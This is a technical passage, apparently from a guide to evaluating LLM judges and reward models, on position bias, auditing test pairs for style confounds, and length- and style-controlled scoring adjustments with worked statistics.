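Readers can calculate every score above from these figures. They can also tell whether a judge is inconsistent or favours one position, because noise splits the disagreements evenly between the last two columns, while position bias puts more of them in one column. If the judge can declare ties, the table needs columns for them, and an average has to count each tie as half a point.

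A judge that is forced to choose must name a winner even when it sees no difference between the responses, and their order may then determine its choice. Allowing ties lets the judge report that it sees no difference, although a tie on a test pair is still at best half right.

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be inaccurate. One that always picked the longer response would never change its verdict with the order, but it could be wrong on every opposed pair. Feng and colleagues did find that judges with fewer reversals tended to do better on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9 across thirteen models.

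### A formatted answer that always came first

The revision history of *Judging the Judges* shows how a fixed order can distort the measurement of another bias. The paper compared Markdown with plain prose on 50 questions. Its style-bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means Markdown always wins. The first version reported scores between 0.76 and 0.92 for all five judges and named style the dominant bias.

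In all 50 pairs, however, the Markdown version stood in slot A, the first place. A judge that liked Markdown and a judge that liked slot A would have got the same score. For the revised version, the paper added 50 mirrored pairs with the same texts in the opposite order. Averaging its results over the five question topics gives these scores:

| Judge | Style bias with both orders |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
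| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

The original finding still holds for three judges, which strongly prefer Markdown, but no longer for GPT-4o, which preferred prose for coding questions and creative writing.

The size of GPT-4o's change also casts doubt on the paper's claim that position bias is negligible. GPT-4o scored at least 0.76 in the original order, so an average of 0.10 over both orders would require a score of −0.56 or lower on the mirrored pairs. That would mean it mostly picked whichever version came first, although it showed almost no position bias on identical responses.

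Position may not explain the whole change. GPT-4o's baseline verdicts on MT-Bench also differ between the two versions of the paper (34 ties in one and 14 in the other), so something else about the judge or procedure changed.

The revision corrected a related mistake with the pairs for measuring length bias. A model had expanded 50 short answers, and the expanded versions went into slot A, but in 16 pairs the answer in slot A was the shorter one. The first version of the paper reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. The revised version used token counts to identify the longer answer in each pair, and found that three of the five judges preferred longer answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score went from −0.24 to +0.40.

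Both of the evaluator's figures are consistent with the same verdicts, if it picked the longer answer in all 16 of the exceptional pairs. The original score apparently counted those verdicts as choices of the shorter answer because they were for slot B. Builders should therefore record which response was in which slot for every call, and convert each verdict from a slot to the response shown there before they calculate anything.

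### Estimating the order effect

Sometimes the verdicts already exist and the order was not balanced. A statistical model can then try to separate position from quality. Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose in 1977, long before LLM judges, by multiplying the odds of a preference by a constant that depends on which item comes first. Cai and colleagues give each judge its own constant:

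log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b* when *i* comes first

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b* when *i* comes second

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the qualities the judge sees in the two items. Half the sum of the two log-odds gives the difference in quality, and half their difference gives *b*. In the earlier example, the log-odds are 3 and −1, which give *q* = 1 and *b* = 2.

If a judge provides probabilities for its verdicts, averaging the log-odds works better than averaging the probabilities. The average of 95.3% and 26.9% is 61.1%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.45 rather than 1. Cai and colleagues point out that such averages generally don't fit any single set of quality scores. Suppose response A is one unit better than B, and B is one unit better than C. With *b* = 2, A leads B by 0.45 and B leads C by the same amount when the probabilities are averaged,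 but A leads C by 1.05 instead of 0.90.

Most judges return only a verdict, and the estimate then has to come from many pairs. If every pair ran in both orders, a simple formula is enough:

*b* = ½ × ln(pairs with the first response picked twice / pairs with the second picked twice)

The quality terms cancel within each pair, so the formula works for any mixture of easy and hard pairs, provided that *b* is the same for all of them and the two verdicts are otherwise independent. For GPT-4o-mini's 27 and 273 pairs, it gives −1.16, very close to the −1.14 from the full model in *BayesJudge*. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it gives −3.3, while the full model gives −4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 has only one pair in one of the two groups, so its data show a very strong preference for the second place but can't determine the size of that preference.

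If no pair is shown in both orders, *b* may be impossible to recover. If the chosen response always came first, a high score could mean a large quality advantage or a large position bias, and more data of this kind wouldn't help separate them. Cai and colleagues show that, without pairs in both orders, the two can be separated if and only if the data contain a loop of comparisons in which the position effects don't cancel. For example, A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. Adding the three log-odds cancels the quality terms and leaves 3*b*.

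Loops occur naturally when a few chatbots are compared with each other many times and each chatbot has one quality score. In a typical test set each response appears in only one pair, so there are no loops, and *b* can be estimated only from pairs shown in both orders. Using loops to estimate *b* also assumes that the judge's preferences fit a single scale. Feng and colleagues found that judges often violate this assumption, for example preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Showing a pair in both orders doesn't require it.

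The models can work with badly unbalanced data. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues used five order-sensitive judges to rank between 5 and 20 chatbots and swapped the response order in only 5% of the comparisons. A method that ignored order predicted human preferences much worse than it had with balanced data. The versions of DIAL that estimated order stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that decided by position alone. This is good evidence that the models can repair a ranking of chatbots, but weaker evidence that they would work for test pairs, because every chatbot took part in many comparisons.

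Both DIAL and BayesJudge use one number for each judge's position bias. If a judge favours the first response on mathematics and the second on essays, that number can be near zero even though order affects many verdicts. Estimating *b* separately for each subset would reveal this. Length and formatting can be added to the same formula as extra terms, but position is the one feature for which a builder can usually collect the missing data, which are the verdicts with the responses swapped. For a new test set, running both orders is simpler than modelling the bias.

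### More than two options

Some tests show a judge several responses at once and ask for the best. Four responses, the usual number in RewardBench 2, have 24 possible orders, and the ten solutions to a RewardMATH problem have more than 3.6 million. A builder doesn't need all of them to balance position. Rotating the list is enough to put every response in every place once:

```
A B C D
B C D A
C D A B
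D A B C
```

Rotation leaves the neighbours mostly unchanged, though. B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, so if a response looks worse after a strong one, B suffers more often than the others. Another set of four orders avoids this:

```
A B D C
B C A D
C D B A
D A C B
```

In a Williams design, every response appears in every position once and directly after each of the other responses once. The design needs as many orders as there are responses when that number is even, and usually twice as many when it is odd.

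If four calls per prompt are too many, a builder can use each of the four orders for a quarter of the prompts in every subset. The builder should also give the chosen response each starting letter equally often, or assign the letters at random, so that the chosen response doesn't always start as A.

Requiring a judge to be right in every order becomes very strict as the number of orders grows. With four responses shown in four orders, a judge that guesses at random would succeed on only 0.4% of prompts. Average accuracy across the orders is easier to interpret, since guessing and always picking the first response both score 25%. Builders should report it alongside the accuracy for each position of the chosen response, because a judge may favour both ends of a list or neglect the middle.

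Labels can also affect an evaluator's choice. If the first response is always labeled "Assistant A", a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. Swapping the responses while keeping the labels in place balances both effects, which is enough for a test. To tell the two effects apart, a builder would have to run some prompts with the label B first.

Judges that grade one response at a time can still be affected by the order in which the rubric lists the scores. A judge might favour scores near the top of the list, whether it runs from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1. Using both orders gives every score the same average position, so a steady preference for the top or bottom should roughly cancel. But a score of 3 is in the middle both times, so a preference for the middle option would remain. Five rotations of the list would put every score in every position, but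 odd sequences such as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 may confuse the judge.

The judge should score both responses in a test pair with the same versions of the rubric. The order of the options then doesn't depend on which response is the chosen one, so it isn't a confound. The order can still make the judge less accurate, for example by moving both responses towards the same score and producing a tie.

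## Checking a finished set for remaining confounds

Matching and balancing control only the features a builder thought of, and correcting one feature can disturb another. Puri and Prakash's evaluation pairs, for example, were close in length, but the harmful responses still contained more hedging. A finished set therefore needs an audit of its own. Six checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, cover most of what a builder can test:

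1. Compare the features of the chosen and rejected responses.
2. Score the rules "pick the longer" and "pick the shorter".
3. Train a classifier on style features alone, and test it on prompts it hasn't seen.
4. Have evaluators score the responses without their prompts.
5. Report evaluators' accuracy on aligned and opposed pairs separately.
6. Paraphrase both responses in every pair and score them again.

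Checks 1 to 3 need no evaluator. Checks 2 and 3 produce surface-only baselines, meaning the accuracy a rule or classifier reaches using only surface features. The other checks help show whether evaluators use the cues that remain.

### The origin in language-inference datasets

The checks come from work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers built a dataset called SNLI by reading photo captions (premises) and writing three sentences (hypotheses) for each: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from a caption without seeing the caption, so the classifier should have scored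 about 34% on SNLI, the share of the most common label. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 52% to 54% on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text.

The workers had taken shortcuts, often writing a false sentence by adding a negation and a true one by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with "animal". Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens belonged to the "might be true" group. These patterns didn't make any single example wrong, and they appear only across the whole dataset, so reading examples one at a time won't reveal them.

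*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that see only the hypothesis can also predict labels in datasets written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that different models leave similar traces. Switching to a different author model may therefore not remove the confound.

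### Checks on the set itself

For check 1, the builder counts each feature in both responses and looks at the differences within pairs as well as the averages. Individual words and symbols deserve the same treatment. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than chance would predict. In a set of pairs, each label covers half of the responses, so the measure reduces to

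score of a word = log(2 × share of the responses containing it that are chosen)

A word equally common on both sides scores zero. A word that appears only once gets an extreme score, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating the scores. A set of a few hundred pairs needs a much smaller addition.

This ranking would have exposed a perfect confound in RewardBench. Wu and colleagues noticed that in every mathematics pair, the chosen solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected solution puts it under an "# Answer" heading. A rule that picks the boxed answer would get all 447 pairs right. The box may help explain why some evaluators got almost every pair in this subset right and others got almost every pair wrong.

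Check 2 needs only the response lengths, and pairs of equal length count as half a point. A score far below 50% for "pick the longer" is as much of a warning as one far above it, because "pick the shorter" then does well. On PPE's code pairs, for example, "pick the longer" scored 31%.

In check 3, a classifier combines many weak clues that might each pass alone. For two responses A and B, let *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on be A's value minus B's on each feature. A logistic regression then learns the weights in

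P(A is the chosen response) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …))

The builder decides at random which response is A. The classifier's formula has no constant term, so swapping A and B exactly reverses the prediction. Useful features include length, line breaks, list items, hedges, average sentence length and the frequency of function words such as "the" and "of". The features should exclude topic words, because with them the classifier may learn content.

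The classifier's training and test data must not share any prompts. In a crossed set, the same chosen answer appears in several pairs, so a classifier trained on one of those pairs can pick the answer in the others because it has memorised it. If several prompts come from one user, they should all go in the training data or all in the test data.

A logistic regression can miss uneven patterns, such as the example in which the chosen response is either 20 tokens longer or 80 tokens shorter. A small decision tree would find that rule, so both are worth running.

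### What 95 pairs can show

Suppose a set has 95 pairs, like RewardBench's AlpacaEval Length subset, and the chosen response is the longer one in 62 of them. "Pick the longer" scores 65%. If length had nothing to do with the label, chance would move the score around 50% with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 95) = 0.10

or 10 points. Anything from 38 to 57 pairs would be unremarkable. Chance produces a split at least as uneven as 62 to 33 only about 0.4% of the time, so this result is a clear warning that the method of building pairs favours longer chosen responses.

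The margin is a check on the method, but an imbalance in the finished set affects scores even if it arose by chance. By the identity for aligned and opposed pairs, an evaluator that is 55 points more accurate on aligned pairs gains 0.153 × 55 = 8.4 points from this set. A split of 55 to 40 would pass the statistical test and still add more than 4 points to that evaluator's score. When rebalancing takes little work, the builder should do it without waiting for a significant result.

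Small sets are poor at detecting small leaks. For a rule whose true accuracy is *q*, the number of pairs needed to detect the leak 80% of the time is about

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − 0.5))²

| True accuracy of the rule | Leak | Pairs to detect it half the time | Pairs to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15 points | 43 | 85 |
| 60% | 10 points | 96 | 190 |
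| 55% | 5 points | 384 | 780 |
| 52% | 2 points | 2,400 | 4,900 |

Detecting a 5-point leak therefore requires about 780 pairs. With 95 pairs, the audit would catch it only about 15% of the time. These numbers assume the pairs are independent. Five pairs drawn from answers to the same question provide less information than five from different questions.

Only the pairs held out for testing count toward a trained classifier's accuracy. Holding out a fifth of 95 pairs leaves 19, with a margin of 22 points. Cross-validation lets the builder test on every pair once. The builder divides the prompts into, say, five groups and trains five classifiers, each tested on the one group left out of its training.

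Checking many features also produces false alarms. With 20 unrelated features and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Before looking at the data, builders should name the most likely confounds, such as length and Markdown. They should apply a stricter threshold to all other features.

### Removing the prompt and splitting the pairs

Check 4 applies the hypothesis-only idea to evaluators by removing the prompts. The meaning of a high score depends on the quality being tested. An answer that says the Suez Canal opened in 1859 is wrong whether or not the evaluator sees the question, so a high score without prompts is harmless in a test of factual accuracy. In a test of instruction following, the prompt should matter a great deal, so if accuracy barely falls without it, something in the responses reveals the label.

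Zou and colleagues ran a version of this check by removing the image from questions about images. They also measured each judge's length bias, which they define as

length bias = (accuracy when the chosen answer is longer) − (accuracy when it is shorter)

The measure of informativeness bias has the same form, with "more informative" in place of "longer". GPT-4o labeled which answer was more informative without seeing the image, and its labels matched human judgments on 91% of a sample of 100 pairs from this benchmark.

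| Judge | All pairs | Image removed | Chosen answer more informative | Chosen answer less informative | Mean of the two | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 55.8% | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% | 59.6% | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 29.3% | 55.8% | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 80.4% | 33.3% | 56.9% | 25.8 |

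Scores above 65% look respectable without a baseline. In this study, the more informative answer was the chosen one in 68% of pairs, so always picking it would have scored 68%. The best of the eight judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6%. Removing the image lowered the judges' scores by less than 3 points, even though the questions were about the image.

The column of means gives nearly the same result as resampling the two groups to equal size, without discarding any data. Resampling brought accuracy down to around 55%. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes out closer to 60%.

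Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 9.9 points for length but 40.6 points for informativeness, so splitting the pairs by length alone would have made it look fairly safe. After the researchers equalised the lengths of the two answers, GPT-4o's informativeness gap fell only from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

The judging instructions asked for depth and detail, so informativeness isn't purely a surface feature here, and the 68% may partly reflect what people reasonably wanted. It still makes the total score weak evidence of whether a judge can check an answer against an image.

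A builder who doesn't know which feature to split on can use the classifier from check 3. Pairs it predicts correctly count as aligned, and the rest count as opposed. Gururangan and colleagues did this with SNLI. The best of the three inference models they tested scored 93.4% on examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Some of that gap may be because the second group is harder for other reasons.

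### Paraphrasing both responses

If an evaluator recognises quality, rewording both responses shouldn't change which one it prefers. Wu and colleagues tested this on RewardBench with 28 changes meant to preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking. They ran them on seven reward models and three LLM judges that were near the top of the leaderboard in December 2024. The changes included paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and letters from other alphabets that look identical to a reader. For the mathematics pairs, they also exchanged the box and the "# Answer" heading. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after a change:

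| Evaluator | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Look-alike letters | Answer formats exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% → 92% | 91% → 75% | 90% → 59% | 95% → 73% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 79% → 77% | 83% → 68% | 83% → 63% | 91% → 71% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 87% → 86% | 85% → 73% | 84% → 60% | 98% → 91% |
| InternLM2-20B | 92% → 91% | 88% → 80% | 88% → 53% | 94% → 95% |
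| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 95% → 95% | 92% → 82% | 92% → 59% | 97% → 83% |

The reward model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes, so the ranking depended heavily on the exact form of the text.

Exchanging the formats gives the clearest evidence of a confound. The mathematics stays the same, but format favours the chosen solution in every original pair and the rejected solution in every changed one. The 22-point fall for the first Skywork model is therefore the difference between its accuracy when format favours the chosen solution and its accuracy when format favours the rejected one. InternLM2-20B lost no accuracy, which shows that a test set can contain a cue that perfectly predicts the chosen solution without that cue affecting every evaluator.

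A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have lost a stylistic cue or may be fragile. Another result from the same study suggests that fragility is part of the cause. Averaged over all the changes, accuracy on RewardBench's Chat pairs fell by 15.3 points for Wu and colleagues' ordinary reward model, but by 7.9 points for the one they had trained to give paraphrases similar scores. Both were tested on the same pairs, so the difference must come from the evaluators.

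A paraphrase can also damage the pair by changing a response's meaning. Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write their paraphrases and checked only a few by hand, so some may have this problem. After paraphrasing, as after any rewrite, the builder has to confirm the labels, and then repeat check 3 on the new text. If the style classifier still does well, the paraphrase didn't remove the cue, and stable evaluator scores prove little.

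Both responses in a pair need the same treatment. In one of the harsher tests, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of the working Python code and "# good" to every line of the faulty code. The evaluators' accuracy dropped to between 10% and 63%. Adding "# bad" to both programs changed accuracy by no more than 7 points for eight of the ten evaluators.

### The audit of Personalized RewardBench

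*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the fuller audits of this kind. The benchmark tests whether evaluators can tell which answer suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each of the 2,830 pairs, following a list of the user's requirements for the chosen response and deliberately avoiding them for the rejected one. Although the same model wrote both, the different instructions could have introduced other differences between chosen and rejected responses.

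The researchers measured word overlap with two standard scores that run from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 is based on shared words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest shared sequence of words. They also trained two logistic regressions on style alone, splitting the data by user into 80% for training and 20% for testing. One used the frequencies of 150 function words. The other used token count, sentence count, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density.

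| Check | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of chosen with rejected, ROUGE-1 | 0.389 | 0.411 | 0.412 |
| Overlap of chosen with rejected, ROUGE-L | 0.243 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| Overlap with the requirements, ROUGE-1 (chosen / rejected) | 0.317 / 0.179 | 0.303 / 0.175 | 0.338 / 0.210 |
| Overlap with the requirements, ROUGE-L (chosen / rejected) | 0.222 / 0.126 | 0.205 / 0.121 | 0.230 / 0.142 |
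| Accuracy of the function-word classifier | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy of the five-measure classifier | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Overlap between the two responses is weak evidence that they are close in style, though Ma and colleagues take it as confirmation. Two copies of one text would overlap completely even if only one had headings and bold type. The overlap with the requirements does show that the chosen responses address them more, as intended. But an evaluator that receives the requirements could then do well by counting the words each response shares with them, so that rule would be a sensible baseline for such a test.

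The classifier results are less reassuring than the researchers suggest. Neither classifier exceeds 65%, so they conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the responses. But all six scores are 11 to 15 points above guessing, and the margin of error for test groups of this size (roughly 150 to 215 pairs) is at most 8 points. On the arts questions, the function-word classifier outscored 14 of the 22 evaluators in the main results, and GPT-5.1 beat it by less than half a point.

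The leak may be larger than it looks. The description suggests that the classifiers labelled one response at a time, which is harder than comparing two responses when one of them must be the chosen one. If so, their accuracy would probably be higher on pairs. Under a simple model in which the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, 65% on single responses corresponds to about 71% on pairs.

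In the benchmark's favour, the classifiers were trained on its own pairs, which gave them an advantage over most of the evaluators. Meeting a user's requirements may also naturally change sentence length or wording, in which case some of the signal comes from the quality being tested.

For the paraphrase check, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrote every response and six reward models scored the new versions. The table adds each model's mean from the benchmark's main results:

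| Reward model | Main results | Audit, original text | Audit, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1B | 66.9% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | 66.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 68.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 59.7% | 60.0% |

Paraphrasing moved accuracy by at most 2.1 points, far less than on RewardBench, which is good evidence that these models weren't relying on exact wording. However, the first two columns are both averages over the same three domains for the original text, so they should agree, but they differ by up to 6.5 points. Until someone explains that difference, we can't conclude much from shifts of a point or two.

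The paraphrases also reduced the ROUGE-1 overlap between chosen and rejected responses from 0.404 to 0.344, which Ma and colleagues interpret as the removal of a template. But a template common to both responses couldn't have revealed the label, and lower overlap means the two had become less alike. Running the style classifiers on the paraphrased text would have directly tested whether style still revealed the label.

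The most serious problem is that the paired responses differ in general quality as well as personal fit, so an evaluator can score well above chance without knowing anything about the user. The main results amount to a missing-input check, since most evaluators saw neither the user's history nor the requirements. If the responses differed only in how well they suited that user, these evaluators should have scored about 50%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% to 76%. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal requirements overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone. Their human ratings are consistent with this explanation. On a five-point scale, helpfulness averaged 4.89 to 4.97 for chosen responses and 4.30 to 4.55 for rejected ones.

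### Reading a failed or passed check

A failed check doesn't prove that evaluators use the cue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested inference models on examples edited so that a model would get them wrong without the premise. Models that saw the premise got most of them right, even though their training data contained the known shortcuts. A high surface-only baseline means that a high evaluator score could have come from the cue. Checks 5 and 6 test whether it did.

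A check can find confounds only in the features, and combinations of features, that it examines. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by hiding the label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither word alone gave any information about the label, so classifiers that saw only one sentence could do no better than guess, while a classifier that saw both could score 100%.

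SNLI itself contains a milder case. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, an early language model, scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that the first classifier had missed. In one of these, adding the word "camera" led the classifier to correctly mark the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" as false, probably because people in captions tend to smile at cameras.

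A confound can cancel out across the full set of test pairs but remain within subsets. If the chosen response is always longer in the mathematics pairs and always shorter in an equal number of code pairs, picking the longer response scores exactly 50% overall, but topic and length together predict every label. Builders should therefore repeat the checks within each subset and, for LLM judges, within each presentation order, though checks on smaller groups can detect only larger confounds.

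When a check fails, Gururangan and colleagues recommend balancing the feature across the labels rather than deleting the pairs that the surface rule gets right. If a builder removed every false hypothesis containing "no", the word would remain mostly under the other two labels and become a clue in the opposite direction. For a length leak, balancing means adding opposed pairs or rewriting some aligned ones, then running all six checks again because the new text may introduce new cues.

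## Adjusting scores when pairs cannot be matched

A builder can't always remove a confound by adding or rewriting pairs. A user's vote applies only to the two texts the user read, so rewriting either one may make the label wrong. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* took 16,038 pairs from votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users and left the responses unchanged, because planted errors can bias "how errors look and occur". Other sets have too little data for strict matching, or contain long reports that would lose useful content if cut to equal length.

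The alternative is to keep the pairs and adjust the score to estimate how an evaluator would have done if the feature had not favoured the chosen response. This requires both aligned and opposed pairs, and a measurement of the feature in every response.

### Accuracy within bands of length difference

The simplest method sorts the pairs by the size of their length gap, as a share of the longer response, and reports accuracy separately for each band:

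accuracy in a band = correct verdicts in the band / pairs in the band

Suppose a set has 80 aligned and 20 opposed pairs, and an evaluator gets 76 and 8 of them right. That is 95% and 40%, the same accuracies as in the first section's example, and the total score is 84%. The bands might look like this:

| Length gap | Aligned pairs: right / total | Opposed pairs: right / total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 8 / 10 | 5 / 8 |
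| 10% to 30% | 28 / 30 | 3 / 8 |
| Over 30% | 40 / 40 | 0 / 4 |

The evaluator follows length more as the length gap grows, which the total of 84% does not show. The pairs in the top band are the closest to matched, and the evaluator got 13 of those 18 right, or 72%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 21 points.

Using bands requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect, and readers can check them by counting. But bands don't produce a single number for ranking evaluators, and adding a second feature multiplies the number of cells. With three bands for length and three for Markdown, each split by direction, 100 pairs would be spread over 36 cells.

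### Reweighting 80 aligned and 20 opposed pairs

Reweighting produces a single number by giving the two directions equal influence:

reweighted score = ½ × (accuracy on aligned pairs) + ½ × (accuracy on opposed pairs)

Giving the aligned and opposed groups equal weight produces a score of ½ × 95 + ½ × 40 = 67.5%. Each aligned pair then counts as 50/80 = 0.625 of a pair and each opposed pair as 50/20 = 2.5 pairs, so one changed verdict on an opposed pair moves the score by 2.5 points. The builder should report pairs of equal length separately.

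The price is a less certain score. With the two group sizes fixed, the 95% margins are

original score: 1.96 × √(0.8² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 80 + 0.2² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 20) = 5.7 points

reweighted score: 1.96 × √(0.5² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 80 + 0.5² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 20) = 11.0 points

The 20 opposed pairs account for about 95% of the variance in the reweighted score. Doubling the aligned pairs to 160 would leave the margin at 10.9 points, while adding 20 opposed pairs would cut it to 8.0. If there is time to collect only a little more data, it should be opposed pairs.

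Equal weights balance the direction of the gap but not its size. In the example, half of the aligned pairs have a gap of over 30%, compared with a fifth of the opposed pairs. A builder can fix this by averaging the scores for the two directions within each band, then weighting each band by its share of all the pairs. This lowers the score to 59.7%. But the four opposed pairs in the last band now carry 22% of the weight, which is a large share for so few pairs.

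### Regression with style terms

A regression uses all the pairs at once and can include several features. For one evaluator, let *d* be the chosen response's value on a feature minus the rejected response's:

log-odds of a correct verdict = *a* + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + …

The coefficients *b* measure how strongly each difference is associated with correct verdicts. Setting every difference to zero leaves only *a*, so the predicted accuracy on pairs with equal style is 1 / (1 + e^−*a*).

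In the example, *d* is +1 for aligned pairs and −1 for opposed ones. The log-odds are 2.94 at 95% accuracy and −0.41 at 40%. Half their sum gives *a* = 1.27, and half their difference gives *b* = 1.67. The adjusted accuracy is 78%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 87%.

The regression's estimate is 10 points above the reweighted score because the regression predicts accuracy on matched pairs, while reweighting estimates accuracy on a balanced mixture of aligned and opposed pairs.

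That prediction depends on the formula. The first section described an evaluator that picks the longer response on 55% of pairs regardless of content and judges the rest on content. It would also score 95% and 40%. On matched pairs, though, it would guess more than half the time, so its accuracy would be 67.5% rather than 78%. We can tell which description is right only from pairs with small gaps, and this data has 18 of them. Reports should therefore include a regression alongside the bands rather than in place of them.

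### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The two best-known regressions of this kind rank chatbots. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the author of the baseline answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With the baseline fixed, their formula reduces to

log-odds that the model wins = *θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d* / *s*) + *ψ* × *γ*

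The first term, *θ*, is the model's strength relative to the baseline. In the second, *d* is the difference in length and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, adding more length has little effect. In the last term, *γ* describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and *ψ* describes how the model responds to that difficulty. Each model has its own *θ*, *φ* and *ψ*, while all models share the values of *γ*.

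After fitting the formula, the researchers delete the length term and average the predicted win probabilities over the instructions. Some models moved a long way:

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |
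| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | Down 12 |

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the p-value for the improvement was 0.07 and Arena users may themselves favour long answers.

A more direct test compared the same model's scores when it was told to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its controlled rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that changing only the requested length moved a model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The remaining variation may mean that the adjustment is incomplete, or that the model really answers better at some lengths.

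The regression can also attribute losses to length when poor quality caused them. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good ones that were already about as long as the baseline's. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression treated the losses as an effect of shortness. A mild penalty on large values of *φ* reduced this to 12.2%. Reweighting did worse under the same attack, with a gain of 40.8 points, because a few good answers can dominate a small group. An evaluator test has the same weakness if its few opposed pairs happen to be unusually easy or hard.

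### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models from users' votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the organisation behind the site, added four style terms:

log-odds that A beats B = *β*_A − *β*_B + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄

Each *β* is a model's strength. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each one, *z* is a normalised version of

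(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) and for much more between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). The coefficients depended on which features the regression included:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
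| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1, a length coefficient of 0.249 implies that an answer one standard deviation longer gets 56% of the votes when the two models are equally strong. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text gets 50.5%.

The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression omits length, because answers with lists tend to be long and the coefficient then includes part of the length effect. A builder who reports a "list bias" from such a regression may have measured mostly the effect of length.

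| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
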